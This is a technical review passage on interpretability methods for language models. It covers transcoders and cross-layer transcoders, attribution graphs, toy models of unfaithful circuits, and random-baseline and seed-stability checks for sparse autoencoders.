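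Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They trained both with a range of sparsity penalties, so the two can be compared at equal L0, and measured how much the model's loss rose when a transcoder replaced one MLP. They report that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. They also read the top examples for 50 random latents of each kind without knowing which kind they were reading. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the SAE's, a negligible difference in samples of this size. However, 16 of the interpretable SAE latents seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 for the transcoder. In 2025, Paulo and others found that transcoder latents scored higher than SAE latents on automated tests of interpretability.

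### Latents that write to several layers

With a transcoder at every layer, researchers can trace a computation from latent to latent. The paths are often long and repetitive because similar latents activate one another layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path made up entirely of latents for Copenhagen.

Their cross-layer transcoder combines such a chain into one latent. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder direction for that layer's MLP output and for every later one. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and ŷ^ℓ is the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output, then

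z^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_(k≤ℓ) W_dec^(k→ℓ) z^k

All the layers train together. The loss is the sum of their squared errors plus a sparsity penalty:

λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖wᵢ^ℓ‖ · zᵢ^ℓ)

Here wᵢ^ℓ is a latent's decoder directions for all layers, concatenated into one vector, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, this penalty is closer to counting active latents than an L1 penalty is. For one analogy prompt, the average path from the input tokens to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder, compared with 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

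Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million latents, with 88 active per token, and left about 11.5% of the MLP outputs unexplained. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, with 235 active per token, and left about 21.7% unexplained. The extra decoders require a lot of computation, and the researchers estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 graphics card.

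### Replacement models

A replacement model is the original model with transcoders in place of its MLPs. The attention layers run as usual. Using it is a harsher substitution test than the usual one with a single SAE, because errors from earlier transcoders change the inputs to later ones.

For the 18-layer model, the replacement model with the largest cross-layer transcoder had the same top token as the original 50% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. Even so, a replacement model whose top token differs from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer.

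For a given prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model, which adds two corrections:

- It takes the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators from the original model's run and keeps them fixed.
- At every layer and token, it adds back whatever the transcoder misses of the MLP's output, as an error term like those in Marks and colleagues' circuits.

The local replacement model then matches every activation and logit of the original exactly. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the transcoder is good. A transcoder that always returned zero would match just as exactly, because its error term would be the MLP's whole output. The error terms are constants, so the two models can still respond differently when the prompt or the activations change.

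### Attribution graphs

When attention and normalisation are held fixed, each latent has a linear effect on the pre-activations of the latents it feeds into directly. An attribution graph shows these linear effects for a single prompt. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active latents, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. The edge from one latent to another equals the first latent's value times the total weight of all direct routes between them, including those through attention heads. The edges into a latent add up to its pre-activation.

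The full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the explained behaviour. They then group similar latents by hand.

Their graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on "36+59=" has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Latents for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate another latent for sums of such numbers, which promotes answers ending in 5. Other latents indicate that the sum is near 92, and together the paths give 95. To check this, the researchers reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" latents in Haiku itself. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the "ends in 9" latents gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92.

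Error terms have no incoming edges, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one. On one prompt, the researchers could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the input tokens with a cross-layer transcoder, and 37% with per-layer transcoders. On a harmful request written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, and the graph did not show why the model refused.

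Fixed attention causes a different problem. The graph includes the information an attention head moves but not why the head attended to that token. For example, Haiku answers "B" when asked what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. Its graph traces this answer to a latent for text that follows "(B)". The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step acts by directing attention. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

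### Higher agreement in 2026

Some replacement models from 2026 match the original model far more often. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied how language models store and retrieve facts about a user, using per-layer transcoders for every MLP in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The replacement models had the same top token as the originals on 97.3% to 98.7% of prompts.

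The test was small, with 50 prompts for each of three operations, so the percentages correspond to 146 and 148 prompts out of 150. It was also narrow, because each prompt stops partway through a fixed output format, and for one operation the only valid continuations are "add", "update", "delete" and "none". Mao and colleagues held attention fixed and added error terms when they traced circuits, but in describing the agreement test they don't say whether they did the same. If they did, the agreement should be exact apart from rounding, and it would be little evidence about the transcoders. The average KL divergence was below 0.003, which is suspiciously low for a model with every MLP replaced and no correction. By comparison, a single SAE at one layer raised the loss by at least 0.06 nats in Delisle and Tan's tests. Model size does not explain the high agreement, since it was the same at 0.6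 billion parameters as at 14 billion.

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained cross-layer transcoders on CLIP, a model that matches images to text. They report that classification accuracy held up, and in some cases improved, when they replaced the MLPs of only the later layers, and also when they replaced the MLPs of all layers but only for the token that summarises the whole image, leaving the image-patch tokens unchanged. Neither setup replaces every MLP for every token. Accuracy is also a looser measure than agreement with the original model, since a replacement that improves accuracy must give different answers from the original on some images.

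### Coding only what training changed

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, made the task easier by replacing less. They wanted to know how training a model to reason at length had changed it. The base model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the target was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which developers had made from it by further training on reasoning transcripts. At each layer, a transcoder T learns only the difference between the two models' MLPs:

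MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_target(x)

The replacement model uses the target's attention layers, the base model's MLPs and these adapters. The table gives the share of tokens on which each model's top prediction differed from the target's, over 5 million tokens of the target's own text.

| Model | Attention from | MLPs | Top-token error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | Base | 39.2% |
| Hybrid | Target | Base | 28.5% |
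| Adapters, L0 of 0.1 | Target | Base plus adapters | 13.6% |
| Adapters, L0 of 10 | Target | Base plus adapters | 9.2% |
| Fine-tuned hybrid | Target | Trained to match the target | 8.5% |

L0 is averaged per layer here, so with 28 layers, an L0 of 0.1 means that fewer than three latents are active per token in the whole model, on average. The hybrid is the fairest baseline because it already has everything from the target except the MLPs. The last row suggests how much of the remaining error comes from the training data, which differed from the target's. On four benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, the adapters typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gained from reasoning training.

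The adapters train on both the KL divergence of the final predictions and the squared error of the residual stream at every layer, much like the second version of Braun and colleagues' end-to-end SAEs. They also train on a bridging loss, which penalises any change in the prediction when one of the two models runs up to some layer and the other finishes from that layer's activation.

Hu and colleagues then tested the target with only its first k layers, only its last k layers, or a single layer replaced. The KL divergence was always lower than with all layers replaced, and it fell steadily as more of the original layers remained. The adapters therefore don't seem to depend on one another's mistakes. Without the bridging loss, the residual stream error stayed low but partial replacement did much more damage, so a small squared error at every layer wasn't enough. The bridging loss trains for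 replacement of the first or last k layers, though, so only the single-layer replacements test a combination that training did not include.

Interventions on the target model itself provide stronger evidence. Hu and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace hesitation words such as "wait" to about 5,600 latents, or 2.4% of the total. Removing these latents from the replacement model shortened its responses by more than half without lowering accuracy on three of the four benchmarks. Suppressing them in the target model also shortened its responses and slightly lowered accuracy. The adapters do not explain the base model's MLPs or any changes to attention.

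### Memorising a repeated example

An SAE that reconstructs activations well with readable latents gives a valid description of them, even if it isn't the most convenient one. A transcoder has to do more, because its latents are supposed to represent steps in a computation, and different steps can produce the same outputs. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example of this, which Olah describes as very preliminary.

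The original "model" takes the absolute value of each entry of a vector. It can do this exactly with two neurons per entry:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each entry in the training data is usually zero and sometimes a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data recovers these neurons almost perfectly. Olah then added repeated copies of one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), which made up about 5% of the data in one experiment. The transcoder then learned a latent that responds specifically to p and outputs p. It had memorised p, even though the original model does not treat p specially.

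This happens because the sparsity penalty favours fewer active latents. The original's method needs three on p, one for each nonzero entry, while a memorising latent needs only one. For example, with only the first three entries and no negative inputs, a latent that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes its value to all three outputs gives exactly (1, 1, 1) on p. The ordinary latents then have to stay off on p, which they can do by changing direction slightly. The one for x₁ might become ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃). Olah saw a similar rotation in his trained transcoder. The changed latents are still right on (1, 0, 0), but on (1, 1, 0) the transcoder returns (0.4, 0.4, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). If two of these entries are rarely nonzero together except in p, the error hardly affects the training loss.

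Memorisation requires both a repeated example and a sparsity penalty. In Olah's experiments, it depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty, so a stronger penalty can make up for less repetition. Web text contains many repeated passages, such as licences and famous quotations. A language model may well have memorised these too, in which case a latent for them is correct, but it is hard to tell whether the model memorised a passage or only the transcoder did.

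### Matching the Jacobian

The two methods differ on inputs close to p. If x₁ falls from 1 to 0.9, the true output is (0.9, 1, 1), while the memorising latent gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes per small change in each input, captures this difference. At p, the memorising transcoder's Jacobian for the first three entries is all ones, while the original's has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input.

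Olah therefore adds a penalty for the difference between the two matrices:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two Jacobians. At p it is 6, because each of the six wrong entries adds 1, although the output error there is zero. Computing full Jacobians for a real layer would take far too much computation, but multiplying both matrices by a random vector v and comparing the results gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant, and takes little computation.

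In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising latent, though some of the ordinary latents remained slightly rotated. A transcoder might still lower the penalty without matching the MLP's computation by using latents with large weights and very negative biases, which barely activate but change the Jacobian a lot. Olah found that a tanh penalty helps prevent this. He also argues that a transcoder for a real model should not match the Jacobian perfectly. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other features, the MLP's Jacobian will include small effects from those features, which a good transcoder should leave out.

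### Two steps rewritten as one

Per-layer transcoders can depart only a limited amount from the original model's computation, because each has to reproduce the output of one MLP before the next begins. Cross-layer transcoders are less constrained and can depart further. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) demonstrates this in a toy model whose circuit is known.

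The toy model has four inputs, each 1 for true or −1 for false, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. Four neurons in the first layer detect the ways in which this can happen:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One neuron in the second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, then e and g are both 1, so i is 1. If only one XOR holds, i is 0.

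A faithful transcoder would use three active latents on this input, for e, g and i. But a single latent in the first layer can compute ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), which is 1 on this input and 0 on the other 15. In a cross-layer transcoder, that latent can write 1 to e and g in the first layer's output and 1 to i in the second's. A complete table of such latents averages 0.75 active latents per input, compared with 1.25 for the faithful version, so its sparsity penalty is lower. The trained transcoder learned a slightly different table of eight latents. It had no active latents in the second layer, yet it reconstructed both layers perfectly.

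Penalising the length of the decoder directions does not prevent this. The penalty uses the length of all the directions joined, and joining three perpendicular directions of length 1 gives a length of √3, or about 1.73. Three separate latents with one direction each would have a total length of 3. Once a latent is active, writing to additional layers therefore adds relatively little to the penalty.

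The one-step explanation gives the right outputs on the 16 training inputs but describes the wrong computation. In it, each latent detects a whole combination of inputs, whereas the model computes each XOR and then combines the results. The outputs also differ outside the training inputs. With a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the original model gets e = 2 and i = 1, while the table of one-step latents gives i = 0. Per-layer transcoders must have an active latent in the second layer to produce i, and in this toy model they learned the model's two actual steps.

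The paper has only preliminary evidence from real language models, where the two kinds of transcoder sometimes give very different circuits for the same behaviour. For Gemma 2 2B's recall of a passage in the MIT software licence, per-layer transcoders gave a circuit that included general latents for lists of verbs, while the cross-layer circuit looked like pure memorisation. Nobody knows the true circuit, so the cross-layer version could be the right one. Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a similar loss in their analogy example. In the per-layer graph, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark appeared to reinforce each other in turn, but this disappears in the cross-layer graph.

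### Latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (October 2026) reported in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder latents are close copies of neurons in the original MLP. They count a latent as a neuron latent if its encoder row and decoder direction both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding weights of the same neuron. They count a neuron's positive and negative values separately.

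They examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the late layers of Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, neuron latents made up 5.9% to 37.1% of the dictionary but 57.9% to 82.8% of all activations. Part of the increase with model size occurs because the larger models have more neurons, while the transcoders stayed equally wide. Neuron latents were much less common in early layers.

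Shabalin and Piotrowski then compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's in Gemma 3 4B. A cosine similarity of 1 would mean that the transcoder and the MLP respond to small input changes in the same proportions. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3, as did the neuron latents alone, while all the other latents together scored only about 0.05. Olah's argument about superposition could explain a score somewhat below 1, but it is harder to reconcile with 0.05.

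Neuron latents are good evidence that a transcoder can find parts the layer really has, but those parts were available without training one. Shabalin and Piotrowski also built replacement models that kept only the most active neurons and passed the result through one trained linear map. These models had a lower KL divergence from the original than transcoders did, even though they reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Evidently, some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's behaviour. This is consistent with the small neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found.

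The remaining latents may still be useful. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers checked whether the best-matching latent responded most strongly to its phrase. It did for 75.6% of phrases, while the best-matching neurons almost never did. The researchers are unsure whether the model itself represents such phrases as units. The Jacobian also describes only the effects of small changes, so a latent could fail a test based on it and still predict the effect of a larger change.

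They also found, in a preliminary test of two open cross-layer transcoders, that the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. One would expect this if such latents skip steps the model actually computes. But a latent that correctly combined the work of neurons in several layers wouldn't closely resemble any one of them either.

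### Testing the graph on the original model

Ameisen and colleagues accept that a replacement model may reach the right output by a different computation from the original model's. They treat an attribution graph as a set of hypotheses and test them by changing latents' contributions inside the original model, as in the addition example. In their case studies, the effects on other latents and on the output were mostly as predicted.

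They also tested the graphs more systematically by ablating individual latents and comparing the effect on later latents with the influence that the graph assigned to each pair. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph is a fairly good guide to which latents affect which. They then made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Over more layers, the direction of the effect became gradually less accurate, and its size could be completely wrong, more so with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect that the fixed normalisation causes the errors in size.

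These results support the short links in a graph much better than the long chains built from them. The interventions in the case studies were also easy tests to pass, because the researchers usually changed a whole group of latents at once, looked mainly at whether effects went in the right direction, and used the range of layers with the largest effect. They held attention patterns fixed at their original values, so the tests give no evidence about how the model chooses what to attend to.

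Such a test fails to detect the unfaithful graph in the Boolean toy model. Suppressing the one-step latent in the original model, at every layer it writes to, removes e, g and i together, and the answer changes from true to false, as the graph predicts. Setting only e to zero after the first layer and letting the second layer run reveals the error. The original model then computes i = ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, but in the replacement model i is still 1, because the latent that writes i does not read e.

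## Random baselines, repeated training and synthetic ground truth

A good score on any of the tests so far is evidence for a code only if a bad code would have scored lower. With tens of thousands of latents, some will track almost any concept by luck, so the same scores might appear even if the latents had nothing to do with the model's features. Researchers have checked this with artificial activations whose features they chose, and by replacing parts of the SAE or the language model with random numbers. They have also retrained the same SAE from a different random start.

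### Activations with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations that fit the superposition hypothesis exactly. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, one for each feature, and combined an average of 20 of them at random strengths in each activation. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data's number of features and average sparsity. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

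When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none (3 of 3,200 for BatchTopK), although they explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, the most common features were present in about 6% of activations and the rarest in 0.0003%. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%.

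Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. The most common 8% of features accounted for about 55% of occurrences, so an SAE could get a decent average score from them alone. The most common 43% accounted for about 99%, yet TopK explained no more variance than the others. One likely reason is that the features were very crowded. With 20 features present in 100 dimensions, about 40 absent features typically have a dot product of at least 1 with the activation, as large as that of a present feature. Even an encoder with all the right directions would therefore select many wrong latents.

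A typical Gemma SAE has 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions, which is only about a third as crowded as the synthetic test, so the test is harsh in this respect. But recovery was possible, since TopK reached 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents for every activation, which allows fewer alternative solutions.

Their artificial features were also independent, unlike those of a real model, so they repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features. TopK again came closest to the true directions. The eight SAEs they tried there rank in almost the same order by explained variance as by recovery. However, two SAEs that both explained about 90% of the variance had average similarities to the true features of 0.64 and 0.49. Explained variance can therefore help compare SAEs on the same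 data, but a high value doesn't show how many features an SAE has found.

### SAEs with random parts

On real activations, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three deliberately handicapped ones. They used two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B:

- Frozen decoder: the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
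- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move, but it has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder rows stay random, so what each latent responds to is largely arbitrary. The thresholds and the decoder still learn.

If the usual metrics measure whether an SAE has learned the model's features, random baselines should score much lower than a fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues report summary scores of 0.85 for the trained SAE and 0.79 for the baselines on explained variance, 0.90 and 0.87 on automated interpretability, 0.72 and 0.69 on sparse probing, and 0.72 and 0.73 on editing facts in RAVEL. They conclude that the baselines match the trained SAEs, and that current metrics cannot be used to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

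The pairs don't all refer to the same baseline, though. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, best latent | Probing, best five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
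| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE on every score. The soft-frozen SAE does as well on RAVEL but worse on probing. The frozen decoder comes close on single-latent probing, but on RAVEL, where an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, its improvement over that score is only a quarter of the trained SAE's. At the other two layers, every SAE, including the trained ones, scores close to 0.5 on RAVEL, so similar scores there are weak evidence that a baseline matches a trained SAE. Across all three layers, the trained SAEs are significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL.

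The word "match" is therefore too strong, but the gaps are still uncomfortably small. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the best single latent from a random encoder scores 0.64. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will correlate with a topic by chance.

Probing and automated interpretability scores depend only on the latents' activity, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen decoder can still train its encoder, so an SAE with a frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for these two scores. Only about 30% of the frozen-encoder SAE's latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Guessing gives 0.5, and the average trained latent scored 0.90. Automated interpretability therefore separates trained latents from this baseline's random ones fairly well.

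RAVEL uses the decoder, but the trained mask in SAEBench's version can combine latents that mean little individually into a useful edit. In Makelov and colleagues' control, which allowed only a few latents per edit, frozen random directions did much worse than directions trained on the task.

A soft-frozen SAE that does well on RAVEL has latents with causal effects. The baseline only weakens the inference that such latents must match the model's own features.

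### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning. If r is a latent's random starting direction, its direction after training can be

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, r typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 with a given feature, so it is already almost at right angles to it. Training can therefore set u almost equal to the feature's direction, which raises the latent's similarity to the feature from 0.02 to about 0.6. The best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09 without any training.

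Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within a soft-frozen latent's reach is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and conclude that these latents are unlikely to align with features beyond chance. The calculation is right about exact alignment, but a similarity of 0.6 between a latent and a feature is still far above chance. Steering with that latent would move the activation substantially along the feature, and the random part of the movement may do little harm.

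They also tried stricter limits with the same kind of SAE at the same layer. In the table, reach is roughly how similar a typical latent could get to a feature. The frozen row has a reach of 0.02 because its directions cannot move. These directions are uniformly random, whereas those in the previous table follow the covariance of real activations.

| Minimum similarity to the start | Reach | Explained variance | Probing, best latent | RAVEL |
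|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0.02 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues point out that the probing and RAVEL scores hardly change between 0.80 and 0.95. The probing score shows no clear trend even when the directions are completely frozen, as expected of a score that depends on the encoder. The RAVEL score, however, drops sharply between 0.95 and a complete freeze, so a small amount of learned movement accounts for most of the performance. A good RAVEL score evidently doesn't require directions that closely match features, but nearly random directions don't seem to be enough.

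An observation from training a JumpReLU SAE inspired the baseline. After 5% of training, the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. Anyone who stopped training when explained variance levelled off might therefore get directions that training had barely changed.

### SAEs trained on a random transformer

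Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of each. One version had the weights from before training. Another had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and a third was like the second but kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, even when the same word appeared twice.

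They measured interpretability by fuzzing, in which a language model is given a latent's description and texts with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens activate the latent. On Pythia-6.9B, SAEs trained on the random models scored about as well as those trained on the real one, while the control scored close to chance. The real and random models were also generally closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the control. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower on interpretability than the real ones.

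The latents in these SAEs may reflect real structure in the activations. A random transformer gives every occurrence of "dog" the same starting vector, and its random layers transform this vector without erasing it. A latent for the token "dog" therefore describes the activations correctly and is easy to put into words, even though the model hasn't learned anything about dogs.

Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if latents there represent more abstract properties. In the random models it stayed low, meaning that most latents responded to only one or a few tokens. The average interpretability score did not reflect this difference. A high score means that a latent responds to something a language model can describe, which is little evidence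 that the transformer learned to represent it.

Human judges can make the same mistake. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Tolga Bolukbasi and others, in which annotators looked for patterns in the sentences that most activated various directions in the language model BERT. The annotators found a pattern for 80% of the model's own coordinates and 82% of random directions, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences.

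A random transformer is a more useful baseline when the property of interest is not visible in individual tokens. In a 2024 study that Shi and colleagues review, Adam Karvonen and others trained SAEs on a transformer that predicts chess moves. The model's input is a list of moves, so it has to infer where the pieces are. The best SAEs scored 0.85 on reconstructing the board from their latents, compared with 0.01 for SAEs on a random transformer. The SAEs on the trained model must have captured something it learned, though linear probes scored higher, at 0.98.

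### Training again from another seed

If an SAE discovers the model's own features, training it again should produce roughly the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, with only their random starting weights different. They paired the latents of two SAEs as Cho and colleagues did, once by their encoder rows and once by their directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

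On an MLP in Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared only 30% of them. On Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The shared latents can't be a coincidence, because in two random dictionaries of the size used for Pythia, a latent's closest match would typically have a similarity of about 0.15, far below 0.7. Average similarities are harder to interpret without such a comparison, so *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every stability score with the value for random dictionaries. It reports that when training compute is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between runs is still within 1.5% of the random value. This fits the slow movement of directions in Korznikov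 and colleagues' JumpReLU SAE.

Agreement between seeds fell with larger dictionaries and with more active latents, and rose with longer training. ReLU and gated SAEs, which use an L1 penalty, agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. Delisle and Tan later also found that an L1 penalty made their most important latents far more reproducible. In a 2025 study by Patrick Leask and others that Shi and colleagues review, 94% of latents recurred between two SAEs. But these SAEs had only 3,072 latents each, and several latents in one could match the same latent in the other.

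Latents that appear in only one run can still be interpretable. Paulo and Belrose found one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.87, but the latent matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and an unrelated description. Any single SAE therefore probably misses many interpretable latents. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is one useful way of dividing up activations, rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

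According to Google DeepMind, all the SAEs in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. The shared starting weights may partly explain any similarity between latents in neighbouring layers of that collection.

Two SAEs can also capture the same information and still disagree about individual latents. For example, suppose one SAE has the directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and another has

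(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½)

Both sets span the same four-dimensional space. But every direction in the first has a similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 with every direction in the second, so the SAEs share no latents by the 0.7 standard.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that, across 96 training runs, individual unstable latents rarely recurred, but the low-dimensional subspaces they spanned did. According to Shi and colleagues, the stable latents carried most of the information relevant to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Unstable latents had weak effects individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms. Changing the seed may therefore have little effect on reconstruction or behaviour, but a description of one unstable latent applies only to the SAE it came from.

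### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Even perfect agreement between seeds would not show that the latents are right, because every run has the same training objective and they could all produce the same error. One possible error is splitting, where a wider dictionary replaces one latent with several, such as a latent for apostrophes with separate latents for apostrophes in different contexts. The new latents may match finer features of the model, but Makelov and colleagues' toy model with two clouds of activations showed that the objective can also reward splitting when there are no finer features.

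Absorption happens when one feature implies another. Suppose a model adds (1, 0) to an activation for any animal and another (0, 1) if the animal is a dog. A cat then gives (1, 0), a dog gives (1, 1), and other text gives (0, 0). Two SAEs can reconstruct all three activations exactly:

| | Accurate SAE | Absorbing SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Animal latent: encoder row | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Animal latent: direction | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
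| Dog latent: encoder row | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Dog latent: direction | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Active on a cat | Animal | Animal |
| Active on a dog | Animal and dog | Dog only |

In the absorbing SAE, the animal latent's pre-activation on a dog is 1 − 1 = 0, so it does not activate. The dog latent's direction includes the animal part instead. If 10% of tokens are about other animals and 5% about dogs, the average number of active latents falls from 0.20 to 0.15 with no loss of accuracy. An L1 penalty also favours absorption because, with directions of length one, the dog latent produces (1, 1) with a value of 1.41, while the accurate SAE uses two latents whose values sum to 2.

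Reconstruction and substitution tests can't distinguish the two SAEs, because their outputs are identical. The animal latent misses a third of the animal tokens, but its top examples wouldn't reveal this, because they are all about animals.

Shi and colleagues describe a real case that David Chanin and others found in Gemma-2-2B in 2025. One latent seemed to detect words beginning with S but did not activate on "short", while a latent for that word did. When the researchers ablated the "short" latent, the logit for the correct first letter fell by more than 6 relative to the other letters, whereas ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed the letter-S component from the latent's direction, so the "short" latent had absorbed the first-letter information.

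In a broader survey, absorption rates reached about 35% and were higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. These rates depend on thresholds the researchers chose by hand, and the task covers only spelling, so they don't show how common absorption is for other concepts.

Hedging, the opposite problem, affects narrow dictionaries. Suppose an SAE has room for one latent, and feature B is present on half of the tokens that have feature A. The two features' directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If the latent adds only A, the squared error on these tokens is 0 when B is absent and 1 when B is present, for an average of 0.5. If it adds A plus half of B, the error is 0.25 every time. Minimising squared error therefore favours a latent that mixes the two features.

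Shi and colleagues point out that a model may itself merge correlated features. A mixed latent would then describe the model correctly, even if it didn't match the properties of the text.

### Latents as canonical units

The trade-off between merging and splitting suggests that no single dictionary size is right. Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are canonical units, meaning that they form a unique and complete set and that none of them breaks down into smaller parts.

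A smaller SAE can be tested for completeness by adding latents from a larger SAE trained on the same activations. In one experiment, adding the latents that resembled none of the smaller SAE's own reduced its squared error by about 10%, so the smaller SAE had missed some information.

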